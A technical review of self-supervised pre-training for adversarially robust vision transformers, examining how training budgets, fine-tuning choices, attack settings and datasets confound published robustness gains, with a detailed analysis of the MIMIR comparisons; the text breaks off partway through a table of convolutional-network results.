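# Comparing self-supervised pre-training for adversarially robust vision transformers: training budgets, fine-tuning and datasets

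## Vision transformers, pre-training and the meaning of robust accuracy

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts a picture into patches and relates the patches to one another. Researchers usually pre-train a ViT first, often on images without labels, and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a task such as naming the object in a photograph. Like other image classifiers, ViTs fail on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gives a wrong answer. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Its natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly.

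Many papers report that a certain way of pre-training raises robust accuracy. In *MIMIR*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained small ViTs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The model trained directly for the task reached a robust accuracy of 26.17%, and the one pre-trained with their own method reached 53.18%. A gap of 27 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the pre-training method is not the only difference between the models, because the pre-trained one went through the training images 900 times in all and the other 300 times. The comparison supports a claim about pre-training only as far as the many other parts of the set-up match.

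### How a vision transformer reads an image

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model splits an image of H × W pixels into HW/P² patches of P × P pixels. For example, a 224 × 224 image with 16 × 16 patches becomes 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each holding 768 colour values (red, green and blue values for each of 256 pixels). A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. The model also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

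The sequence then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention compares every vector with every other, turns the comparisons into weights, and builds a new vector for each position as a weighted sum over the whole sequence. A small network then processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a classifier takes the class token and outputs a probability for every class. The base size, ViT-B, has 12 layers and about 86 million weights. ViT-S has the same number of layers, but its vectors are half as long and it has about 22 million weights. ViT-T is smaller still.

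Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older standard, slide small filters across the picture. This builds in the useful assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A ViT has to learn most of this from examples, because attention links all patches from the first layer on and the position vectors start out with no information about which patches adjoin. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained both kinds of network on subsets of a very large photo collection and found that a ViT did much worse than a CNN using similar compute when trained on 9 million images, but better when trained on 90 million or more.

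Academic robustness studies often use datasets of 50,000 images, and ViTs are at a severe disadvantage at that size. Choi, Park and Cho (2026), in *Grid-Preserving Knowledge Distillation*, trained a tiny ViT on CIFAR-10 alone and got a natural accuracy of 88.70% with all the images and 65.83% with a fifth of them. When a CNN guided the ViT during training, these figures rose to 97.25% and 93.20%. The CNN had seen only the same images, so they held enough information, but the plain ViT failed to extract it. Using a bigger model did not help. On Tiny-ImageNet, a somewhat larger dataset, the unguided ViT's error was 51.07% at the tiny size and 52.72% at the base size.

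So a ViT trained from random weights on a small dataset is a weak baseline, and almost any sensible pre-training has room to improve its accuracy even on unaltered images. This also affects robust accuracy, since a model cannot count as robust on an image that it already gets wrong. In the example from Xu and colleagues, natural accuracy rose too, from 75.36% to 88.11%. Dividing robust accuracy by natural accuracy partly separates better recognition from better resistance to attack. Of the images it classified correctly when unaltered, the directly trained model still classified about 35% correctly under attack, and the pre-trained model about 60%. Better recognition therefore explains only part of the gain in robust accuracy.

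### The families of pre-training

Supervised pre-training uses labels. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained on up to 303 million labelled images, then replaced the output layer with a new one for the final task. Methods that pre-train without labels are usually compared with supervised pre-training.

Contrastive learning trains the model to recognise that two views come from the same picture. In MoCo v3, the method of Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, the computer takes two random crops of each image and distorts their colours. One network encodes a crop as a vector q. Another network, whose weights follow those of the first as a slow moving average, encodes the other crop as k⁺ and crops of different images as k⁻. Training minimises

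$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{k^-} e^{(q\cdot k^- \,-\, q\cdot k^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near matches from far ones. The loss is small when q lies close to its partner and far from everything else. Chen and colleagues also found a trap for anyone comparing methods. Unstable training of a ViT often does not collapse; it costs 1 to 3 points of accuracy, and nobody notices without a more stable run to set beside it. A badly tuned run can thus pass for a poor method.

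Self-distillation drops the comparison with other images. In DINO, introduced in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021), a student network is trained to reproduce a teacher network's output on a different crop of the same image. The teacher is again a moving average of the student. The two could agree trivially by giving the same output for every image, so the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's output and then sharpens it. These corrections have opposite effects, and each prevents the kind of collapse that the other alone would encourage. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) scaled the approach to a model with 7 billion weights and transferred its abilities to small, base and large ViTs. A ViT-S from that family therefore benefits from more training than any ViT-S pre-trained on its own has had.

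A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by predicting hidden parts of images. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, hide 75% of the patches at random, which leaves 49 of 196. The ViT encoder processes only those 49, so one pass through the data takes much less compute than in ordinary training. A much smaller decoder then predicts the pixels of the hidden patches, and the loss is the mean squared error on them. After pre-training, the decoder is discarded and the encoder is used for the final task.

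CLIP learns from images paired with captions. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. From a batch of N pairs, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to give the N true pairings a high similarity and the N² − N false ones a low similarity. Sources differ on whether this counts as self-supervised. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 pre-trained models, classifies CLIP as self-supervised, while Siméoni and colleagues call it weakly supervised because the captions partly serve as labels.

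All of these methods have, or could have, an adversarial version, in which an attack alters the images before the model trains on them. When pre-training uses labels, this is ordinary adversarial training on a large dataset, and the *Guide* includes five such models. Xu and colleagues' MIMIR adapts the masked autoencoder. Because an autoencoder outputs no classes, the attack changes the visible patches to make the reconstruction as bad as possible, and the model is trained to reconstruct the clean image. A small penalty also reduces the information the encoder retains about the altered input. For CLIP, *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) cites Robust CLIP and Sim-CLIP, which adversarially fine-tune an existing model without labels.

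Adversarial pre-training is attractive because a model might be made robust once and then reused on new tasks. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives this hope some theoretical support. It shows that a simplified transformer, adversarially pre-trained on artificial data, can carry its robustness over to new tasks without further adversarial training, whereas a normally pre-trained one cannot reach the optimum even with unlimited pre-training tasks. But photographs are very different from Gaussian mixtures, and Xu and colleagues still fine-tune adversarially after their adversarial pre-training.

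### What the attacker does

Write x for an image, y for its correct class, and f with weights θ for the model. The loss L is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

The condition under the maximum means that each colour value can change by at most ε. But all of them can change at once, and even a 32 × 32 image has 3,072 colour values.

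Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so attacks search for a good δ. A published robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because a better search could find changes that the first one missed and lower the figure.

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the basis of a defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It repeats one update:

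$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x_k),y)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker uses the gradient ∇ to find whether raising each colour value would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original image back within that bound. PGD-10 applies ten such updates. Some versions start from the original image, as in the *Guide*, and others from a random point within the bound, which is how *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes the defence of Madry and colleagues.

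Here is one step of the attack on four colour values, after a random start and a few earlier steps. The values are on the usual 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| | Value A | Value B | Value C | Value D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 120 | 200 | 31 | 254 |
| Current image | 127 | 196 | 33 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.8 | −0.001 | −0.3 | +0.05 |
| After a step of 2 | 129 | 194 | 31 | 256 |
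| Permitted range | 112 to 128 | 192 to 208 | 23 to 39 | 246 to 255 |
| New image | 128 | 194 | 31 | 255 |

Value A overshoots its bound and is returned to 128. Value D reaches the top of the colour scale. Value B moves as far as value C although its gradient is 300 times smaller. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, which is more than the permitted range's full width of 16, so PGD-10 with these settings can cross the whole range if it starts on the wrong side.

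### Training against attacks

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. For each batch of images the computer first runs the attack against the current model and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. Adversarial training takes more computation, roughly ten times as much with a ten-step attack, and usually lowers natural accuracy.

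TRADES is a widely used alternative that puts the trade-off between natural and robust accuracy under the defender's control. With x′ for the attacked image, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities shift under attack, and β sets the weight of that shift. Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Plain adversarial training uses only the 0.6 and assigns a loss of 0.51. TRADES with β = 6 assigns 0.105 + 6 × 0.226, or about 1.46, nearly all of it from the shift. In the original TRADES, the attacker also maximises the KL term. The *Guide* instead uses the same cross-entropy attack for both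 methods, so that only the loss differs between them.

For the final measurement most recent studies use AutoAttack, which runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy.
- APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss and steers the model towards particular wrong classes.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
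- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square regions and keeps the changes that help, judging only by the model's outputs.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The choice of attack can change a ranking. Among the ViTs that Xu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without pre-training, standard adversarial training and a less compute-intensive variant, Fast AT, scored almost the same under PGD, at 32.84% and 32.57%. Under AutoAttack they scored 26.17% and 21.41%. A PGD figure from one paper therefore can't be compared with an AutoAttack figure from another, even at the same ε.

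### The three datasets

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets of labelled photographs. The bounds are the usual ones, which Xu and colleagues use.

| Dataset | Training images | Usual image size | Classes | Training images per class | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100,000 | 64 × 64 | 200 | 500 | 8/255 |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | 224 × 224 | 1,000 | about 1,280 | 4/255 |

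Papers write the bound as a fraction because models usually receive colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. A bound of 8/255 lets each value change by about 3% of the full range, and 4/255 by half of that. A robust accuracy of 50% therefore means something different on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, where the changes are smaller but the model has to choose among a hundred times as many classes. Some studies depart from these conventional bounds. The *Guide*, for example, trains with 4/255 on all six of its datasets.

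CIFAR-10 is popular because experiments on it are quick, and *Powerful Design of Small Vision Transformer on CIFAR10* (2025) recommends it for rapid testing of new ideas. It cites a natural accuracy of only 80% for a tiny ViT without pre-training, compared with 88.70% for Choi and colleagues' model, which also had no pre-training. Differences in the training recipe and model details can evidently change accuracy by almost nine points, as much as many papers claim to gain from a pre-training method. Image size also matters, since a 32 × 32 image contains only four 16 × 16 patches, so researchers have to use smaller patches or enlarge the image.

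### From pre-training to a robust accuracy

A typical study pre-trains a ViT, fine-tunes it on labelled images and then attacks it. The reported robust accuracy depends on decisions at every stage.

Researchers pre-training a model choose the objective, the images, the number of passes through them, the size of the model, and whether to perturb the images adversarially. They tend to name the model after its objective alone, but the original CLIP and MAE differ in their data as well as their objectives. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and MAE on 1.28 million images without captions.

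Fine-tuning can update all the weights, or only a new linear classifier on top of fixed ones (a linear probe). This choice can reverse the ranking of two pre-training methods. For the large ViT on ImageNet, He and colleagues report a natural accuracy of 84.9% for the masked autoencoder after full fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues report 84.1% for MoCo v3. With a linear probe, the masked autoencoder gets 73.5% and MoCo v3 gets 77.6%. All four figures were measured without an attacker. Researchers studying robustness must also choose whether to fine-tune on clean or attacked images and, for attacked images, the loss, the number of attack steps, ε and the number of epochs (passes through the training set).

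*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021), an early study, found that pre-training on larger sets of clean images did not significantly improve robustness by itself. If most of the robustness comes from adversarial fine-tuning, a pre-training method should be judged by how good a starting point it provides, and comparing two methods requires giving both the same fine-tuning.

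The researchers fix the attack's ε, method, number of steps and test images. Shao and colleagues attacked 1,000 images, and Xu and colleagues used 5,000 for ImageNet. A robust accuracy near 50% has a sampling standard error of about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and about 0.7 points with 5,000.

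## What an equal training budget means: epochs, update steps, passes and hours

Xu and colleagues pre-trained one ViT on CIFAR-10 and trained another end-to-end, that is, for the final task from random weights. The pre-trained ViT went through the training images three times as often (three times as many epochs) but, by their timings, needed about a third fewer hours. Epochs and hours measure different things, so saying that two models had "the same training budget" means little without a unit, and researchers use at least six.

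| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch | One pass through the training set | The size of the set and the work per image |
| Images seen | Epochs times the number of training images | Whether the images are new or repeated, and the work per image |
| Update step | One change of the model's weights, based on one batch of images | The size of the batch and the work per image |
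| Forward-backward pass | One run of an image through the network, and one run back to get the gradients | The size of the network and the number of patches |
| Floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Single additions and multiplications | Time spent loading images or waiting for memory |
| Hours | Time on stated hardware | How efficient the code is, and how it would run on other hardware |

### From epochs to update steps

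For a training set of N images and batches of B images,

$$\text{images seen} = \text{epochs} \times N, \qquad \text{update steps} = \frac{\text{epochs} \times N}{B}$$

Xu and colleagues pre-train for 800 epochs on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 their batch size is 512, which gives 800 × 50,000 / 512, or about 78,000 steps.

| Dataset | Batch size | Steps per epoch | Steps in 800 epochs | Images seen in 800 epochs |
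|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 98 | about 78,000 | 40 million |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 512 | 195 | about 156,000 | 80 million |
| ImageNet-1K | 2,048 | 626 | about 500,000 | 1.02 billion |

So 800 epochs can mean processing 40 million images or a billion, depending on the size of the dataset. On ImageNet, a model processes 40 million images in 31 epochs. AdvXL, a method for adversarial training on web-scale collections, fine-tunes for 20 epochs but takes longer than Xu and colleagues' training because its datasets are so large.

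Counting update steps makes the comparison depend on batch size instead of dataset size. A gradient averaged over 2,048 images is less noisy than one averaged over 128, so a step with the larger batch usually improves the model more. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues fine-tune for 100 epochs with batches of 128, which takes 39,000 steps. That is half as many steps as pre-training, but only an eighth as many epochs. The paper does not give the batch size for the end-to-end runs. If it was also 128, their 300 epochs took 117,000 steps, as many as pre-training and fine-tuning together. If it was 512, they took 29,000 steps, a quarter of the pre-trained model's total.

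Whether researchers match epochs or update steps matters most when they compare datasets of different sizes. In *Are Large-scale Datasets Necessary for Self-Supervised Pre-training?*, El-Nouby, Izacard and colleagues (2021) pre-trained ViTs on all of ImageNet, a tenth of it and a hundredth of it. Training for 300 epochs on each would have given the model with the smallest dataset a hundredth of the updates, confounding the effect of fewer images with that of less training. They therefore kept the number of updates the same by training for 300, 3,000 and 30,000 epochs, respectively. They then fine-tuned the models to recognise species in iNaturalist-2019 photographs and measured natural accuracy. BEiT, in this table, is similar to the masked autoencoder but predicts a code for each hidden patch rather than its pixels.

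| Pre-training method | 1% of ImageNet | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 71.6 | 75.0 | 75.8 |
| DINO | 70.1 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| BEiT | 74.1 | 74.5 | 75.2 |

DINO trails BEiT by 4.0 points on the smallest set and leads by 3.2 on the full one. Because the number of updates was held constant, this reversal must come from the images. El-Nouby and colleagues also varied the schedule on the 10% subset and found that nearly 3,000 epochs were crucial for the good result, while much longer training led to slight overfitting. Training on the small set for the usual 300 epochs would have made it look as if masked prediction needs a lot of data.

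*Self-supervised Pretraining of Visual Features in the Wild* (2021) separates the same two effects in convolutional networks at a much larger scale. One epoch over a billion images has as many updates as 32 epochs over 32 million. With updates matched this way, good results required only about ten times as many distinct images as ImageNet contains.

None of these experiments involved adversarial attacks, but they are relevant to robustness papers that report results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Training for the same number of epochs on the two datasets does not make the training comparable.

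### Passes, operations and the price of an attack

Counting passes explains why ten-step adversarial training costs roughly ten times as much as ordinary training. Each of the k attack steps takes one forward-backward pass, and one more pass gives the gradient for the weights. An update therefore costs

$$k + 1 \text{ passes}$$

or 11 for PGD-10, compared with 1 for ordinary training.

This count treats all passes as equal, but they take slightly different amounts of computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the floating-point operations of adversarial training for convolutional networks, using one forward run as the unit. An ordinary update takes about 3 units, 1 forward and 2 backward. An attack step takes only about 2, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights.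 Plain PGD-10 training therefore takes 10 × 2 + 3 = 23 units, or 7.7 times an ordinary update rather than 11 times. With the TRADES loss, Bartoldson and colleagues count 27 units, nine times an ordinary update: 20 for the attack, 1 for the clean outputs that the attack needs, 2 for the forward runs on clean and attacked images, and 4 for a backward run through both. So two studies that both use "10-step adversarial training" can differ by 17% in operations because of the loss alone.

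Masking, by contrast, reduces the compute per pass, because the encoder in Xu and colleagues' MIMIR processes only a quarter of the patches. Most of a ViT's computation is proportional to the number of patches, so it falls to a quarter, and the comparisons between patches grow with the square of that number, so they fall to a sixteenth. A pass through the encoder therefore takes at most a quarter of the compute of a full one. The decoder processes every patch, but it has only about 2% of the ViT-S encoder's weights, with two layers and vectors of length 128 against the encoder's twelve layers and vectors of length 384.

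MIMIR pre-training uses a one-step attack, so each update takes two passes. Each needs a quarter of the compute of a full pass, so together they equal about half a full pass per image. PGD-10 fine-tuning takes 11 full passes per image, or about 22 times as much compute.

### One schedule in six units

Xu and colleagues compare 800 epochs of pre-training plus 100 of fine-tuning with 300 epochs of end-to-end training, a comparison they describe as common practice in work on pre-training. The hours below are for four A6000 graphics cards, and they extrapolated them from the time of a single epoch. The step count assumes batches of 128 for the end-to-end run. For ViT-S on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, the two schedules compare as follows.

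| Unit | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Together | End-to-end | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 800 | 100 | 900 | 300 | 3.0 |
| Images seen | 40 million | 5 million | 45 million | 15 million | 3.0 |
| Update steps | 78,000 | 39,000 | 117,000 | 117,000 | 1.0 |
| Full passes per training image | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 3,300 | 0.45 |
| Operations per training image, in forward runs | 1,000 | 2,300 | 3,300 | 6,900 | 0.48 |
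| Hours | 4.09 | 4.15 | 8.24 | 12.44 | 0.66 |

Depending on how training is measured, the pre-trained model received three times as much as its rival, the same amount, or less than half as much. It didn't use more computing time, so computing time can't explain its large gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 30 million additional image presentations could still have contributed to the gain.

Training time is also not proportional to the number of passes. Pre-training accounts for 400 passes against 3,300 end-to-end, which suggests about 1.5 hours, but it took 4.09. Much of that time evidently went on something other than the encoder. An ordinary masked autoencoder, which skips the attack and so needs half as many passes, still took 3.58 hours. Enlarging the patches from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 pixels cuts their number from 256 to 16, yet Xu and colleagues report that pre-training time fell only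 from 4.15 hours to 1.7.

Comparing their ten-step training (12.44 hours) with Fast AT, which uses a one-step attack (3.61 hours), gives a rough estimate of this overhead. If time grows linearly with the number of passes, about 20 seconds of each epoch do not depend on the attack. Loading and cropping the images probably account for part of that. Over 800 epochs this adds up to 4.4 hours, about as long as the whole pre-training took. A schedule with many epochs that each take little compute repeats this fixed overhead many times, and a count of passes or operations does not include it.

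All these calculations assume ten attack steps in both fine-tuning and end-to-end training. With one step, end-to-end training takes less computation than pre-training plus fine-tuning. The next table gives the hours for ViT-S on all three datasets, again comparing 800 epochs of pre-training plus 100 of fine-tuning with 300 epochs of end-to-end training.

| Dataset | Ten steps: pre-trained | Ten steps: end-to-end | One step: pre-trained | One step: end-to-end |
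|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.24 | 12.44 | 5.29 | 3.61 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.39 | 25.50 | 10.77 | 5.64 |
| ImageNet-1K | 123.77 | 187.64 | 76.65 | 46.29 |

With ten attack steps on ImageNet, the pre-trained model takes 61.22 hours plus a third of 187.64 hours, which is 34% less time than training from scratch. With one step, it takes 66% more. Under the same linear assumption, the pre-trained schedule starts to take less time at four attack steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and at five on Tiny-ImageNet.

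This matters because Xu and colleagues used ten attack steps on the two small datasets, but only two or three for their main ImageNet models. They also fine-tuned most of those models for 300 epochs rather than 100. Based on interpolation between their timings, fine-tuning a ViT-S for 300 epochs with three attack steps would take about 78 hours, or about 139 with pre-training included. The pre-trained model would then have the larger budget, whether measured in epochs, update steps, passes or hours. The claim that the method saves time holds for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but not for the best ImageNet results.

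A comparison between MIMIR and an ordinary masked autoencoder is much better matched. Both had 800 epochs of pre-training and the same fine-tuning, and their pre-training times differ by 14% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet. However, this comparison measures only what the attack and the information penalty add to masked pre-training.

### Sharing the cost of pre-training

Xu and colleagues defend their longer schedule partly by arguing that one pre-trained model can serve many fine-tuning runs. They tried six kinds of adversarial training. Training a model end-to-end for each kind took 6 × 300 = 1,800 epochs, while pre-training one shared model for 800 epochs and fine-tuning it for 100 epochs for each kind took 800 + 6 × 100 = 1,400.

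Let P be the cost of pre-training, F the cost of one fine-tuning run and E the cost of one end-to-end run. Over n runs, pre-training is cheaper when

$$P + nF < nE, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad n > \frac{P}{E-F}$$

Measured in epochs, the threshold is 800 / (300 − 100) = 4 runs, so pre-training reduces the total from the fifth run onward. Measured in hours on CIFAR-10, the threshold is 0.49 runs with ten attack steps, so pre-training saves time from the first run. With one attack step it is 1.7, so pre-training saves time from the second run.

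The argument fails if fine-tuning is as long as end-to-end training, because E − F is then zero and no number of runs makes up for the pre-training. This is the case for the ImageNet models that are fine-tuned for 300 epochs and compared with 300 epochs of end-to-end training.

Pre-training compute also cannot be divided among runs that cannot use the same weights. Xu and colleagues use patches of 2 × 2 pixels on CIFAR-10, 4 × 4 on Tiny-ImageNet and 16 × 16 on ImageNet, and they pre-train a separate model for each dataset and architecture. Runs with six different losses on one dataset can share a pre-trained model, but someone who wants a single robust classifier has only one run, so all the pre-training compute counts toward it. A model trained end-to-end can also be fine-tuned for new tasks, so a fair comparison would divide its training compute in the same way.

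Sharing one pre-training run across six fine-tuned models can reduce the compute per model, but each model has still had the full 800 epochs of pre-training. To find out whether the objective or the longer training made the model robust, one needs a comparison model that has processed the same number of images, counting repeats.

A recent study outside robustness research keeps the two questions apart. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, asked whether models that answer questions about images need a separately pre-trained image encoder. Their unit is lifetime compute, the operations of every training stage added together:

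$$C_{\text{lifetime}} = \sum_{s} C_s$$

where s runs over the stages. They built every part from random weights on common data. At equal lifetime compute, encoders pre-trained with 7.4% or 15% of the budget did about as well as one trained jointly with the rest of the model, and spending 60% on pre-training clearly hurt.

Brown and colleagues then repeated the comparison without counting pre-training, because in practice people often download an encoder that someone else has trained. They held the later training constant and made the pre-training up to 6.4 times longer. The encoder's linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 84.4%, but the finished model answered questions best after the shortest pre-training. This result may not hold for robustness, where fine-tuning and testing are quite different, but a robustness paper could easily make the comparison both ways. If a method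 wins both when pre-training counts in full and when it doesn't count at all, the argument about sharing doesn't affect the result.

### When an epoch is not one pass through the data

Some self-supervised methods process several versions of each image in every epoch. DINO and its successor iBOT use multi-crop: by default they take two large crops of 224 × 224 pixels and ten small ones of 96 × 96. *iBOT* (2021) proposes multiplying the number of epochs by a factor that reflects the additional pixels:

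$$r = 2 + 10 \times \left(\frac{96}{224}\right)^2 = 3.84$$

The paper rounds DINO's factor to 4, so 800 epochs of DINO correspond to about 3,200 effective epochs. The factor is about 3 for SwAV (a clustering method with six small crops), 2 for contrastive methods with two views, and 1 for BEiT.

The masked autoencoder would also have a factor of 1, which overstates its work. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a DINO student processes 2 × 196 + 10 × 36 = 752 patches per image in each epoch, while a masked autoencoder's encoder processes 49. Two ViTs both pre-trained for 800 epochs can thus differ fifteenfold in the number of patches they process.

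Such differences are large enough to change a ranking. With a linear probe on ImageNet and 800 epochs for a ViT-S, *iBOT* reports these natural accuracies:

| Method | Without multi-crop | With multi-crop |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 73.7% | 77.0% |
| iBOT | 76.2% | 77.9% |

iBOT wins in both columns. But DINO with multi-crop beats iBOT without it, so a careless comparison at equal epochs would name the wrong method as the better one. Not all of the gain need come from the additional computation, because small crops also make the task different. Effective epochs correct only for the amount of work.

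Synthetic training data makes it unclear which images an epoch covers. Xu and colleagues add 5 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10 and 1 million to Tiny-ImageNet, but none to ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 epoch probably still covered about 50,000 images, some of them generated, because one epoch of PGD-10 training took only about 150 seconds. To run 5 million images through 11 passes each in that time, four graphics cards would have to manage some 370,000 passes a second, far more than they can. If an epoch did cover all the real and generated images, every CIFAR-10 step count above would be about a hundred times too low.

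Bartoldson and colleagues use "epoch" in two senses. In their main experiments an epoch is 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10, even when almost every image is new. A run on 100 million generated images then lasts 2,000 epochs, although the model sees each image only once. Elsewhere an epoch is one pass through a collection of 100 million images. They trained their best model on 500 million generated images, which is 10,000 epochs in the first sense and 5 in the second. In several of their final runs they also mixed in one real image for every seven generated ones, so the model saw each real image once every eight of the shorter epochs. With synthetic data, it is much safer to report the number of images seen and the number of distinct images than the number of epochs.

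### Why a curve is better than a point

Even when two methods receive the same training budget in a sensible unit, the comparison holds only at that budget, because methods improve at different speeds.

In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) pre-trained ViT-B models with iBOT on all of ImageNet and on a random half of it, measuring the budget in images seen. They then classified test images by their nearest neighbours among the model's outputs. The half-size set led by 0.93 points after 20 million images but trailed by 4.65 after 100 million, so a comparison at only the smaller budget would have favoured discarding half the data. Longer training did not always help. On full ImageNet, average accuracy rose from 65.27% at 50 million images to 67.43% at 100 million, but had fallen to 66.26% at 400 million.

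The same caution applies to Englert and Dubbelman's (2026) comparison of objectives, *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*. They trained ViT-B encoders on the same video collection for 80,000 updates each. With the encoder's weights frozen, DINOv2, a later version of DINO, reached 62.2% on ImageNet and the masked autoencoder 42.7%. They note that equal updates do not mean equal operations or time, and their runs took between 144 and 224 GPU-hours. More importantly, 80,000 updates are few compared with the roughly 499,000 used to train the original masked autoencoder, whose linear-probe accuracy was still rising after 1,600 epochs. The gap of nearly 20 points shows which method learns faster on a small budget. They limit their claims to that setting and do not rank the methods at their best.

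A comparison at equal compute can also be unfair if one method uses its compute inefficiently. Bartoldson and colleagues trained convolutional networks, not transformers, at many budgets and measured their robust accuracy. They used the resulting curves to predict how to divide a given number of operations between a larger network and more images. With the same training budget as the previous record holder, they trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more data, and it reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the record holder.

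Plotting results against training length takes a lot of compute, particularly with adversarial training. Testing a long run at its halfway mark is no substitute for a run half as long, because most recipes lower the learning rate gradually until the end, which leaves the halfway model unfinished. Barseghyan et al. and Brown et al. avoid most of this compute by keeping the learning rate constant and lowering it only over the last 10% of training. Runs of different lengths can then share their beginning and branch off for the final stretch. Xu et al. use a gradual (cosine) decay, which requires a complete run for every point.

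They did plot one such curve, by pre-training ViT-S models for different numbers of epochs, fine-tuning each for 50 epochs, and attacking them with PGD-20. With longer pre-training, the reconstruction loss fell and both natural and robust accuracy rose. They saw no sign of a limit within the range tested and expect still longer pre-training to help. Since the fine-tuning was the same throughout, this is good evidence that pre-training contributes to robustness. It also means that the gain they report at 800 epochs would have been smaller with a shorter pre-training schedule.

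The total budget also grew along this curve, and there is no matching curve for end-to-end training. The 800 + 100 schedule on CIFAR-10 takes about as many hours as 200 epochs of end-to-end PGD-10 training. It processes as many images as 900 end-to-end epochs, which would take over 37 hours. Robust accuracies at 200, 300 and 900 end-to-end epochs would show how much of the 27-point gap on CIFAR-10 remains when budgets are matched by hours or by images seen.

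## Evidence from papers that propose a pre-training method

The two CIFAR-10 models that differ by 27 points come from a paper in which Xu and colleagues propose a pre-training method, MIMIR. Most published claims about pre-training and robustness come from papers that propose a method. Such a paper can show that a complete recipe reaches a certain robust accuracy. To show that the pre-training objective is responsible, it also needs a control, a model trained in the same way except for the objective.

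Even a good control can be at a disadvantage, because authors tend to try many versions of their own method but run each competing method once with default settings or copy its published result. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the results of each vary between settings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of six settings for one method will beat a single setting of the other by 1.27 points on average, without any dishonesty. Several of the gains below are about that size.

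### An early result with convolutional networks

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, pre-trained most of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without labels, using three tasks. In Selfie, the network picks the patch that fills a gap in the image. In Rotation, it predicts how far the image has been turned, and in Jigsaw, it predicts the order of shuffled pieces. For the adversarial version of each task, an attack altered the images during pre-training. They then adversarially fine-tuned every model with PGD-10. Without pre-training, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.22%.

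| Pre-training | Selfie | Rotation | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.42 | 50.95 | 50.94 |
| Adversarial | 51.05 | 50.40 | 49.61 |

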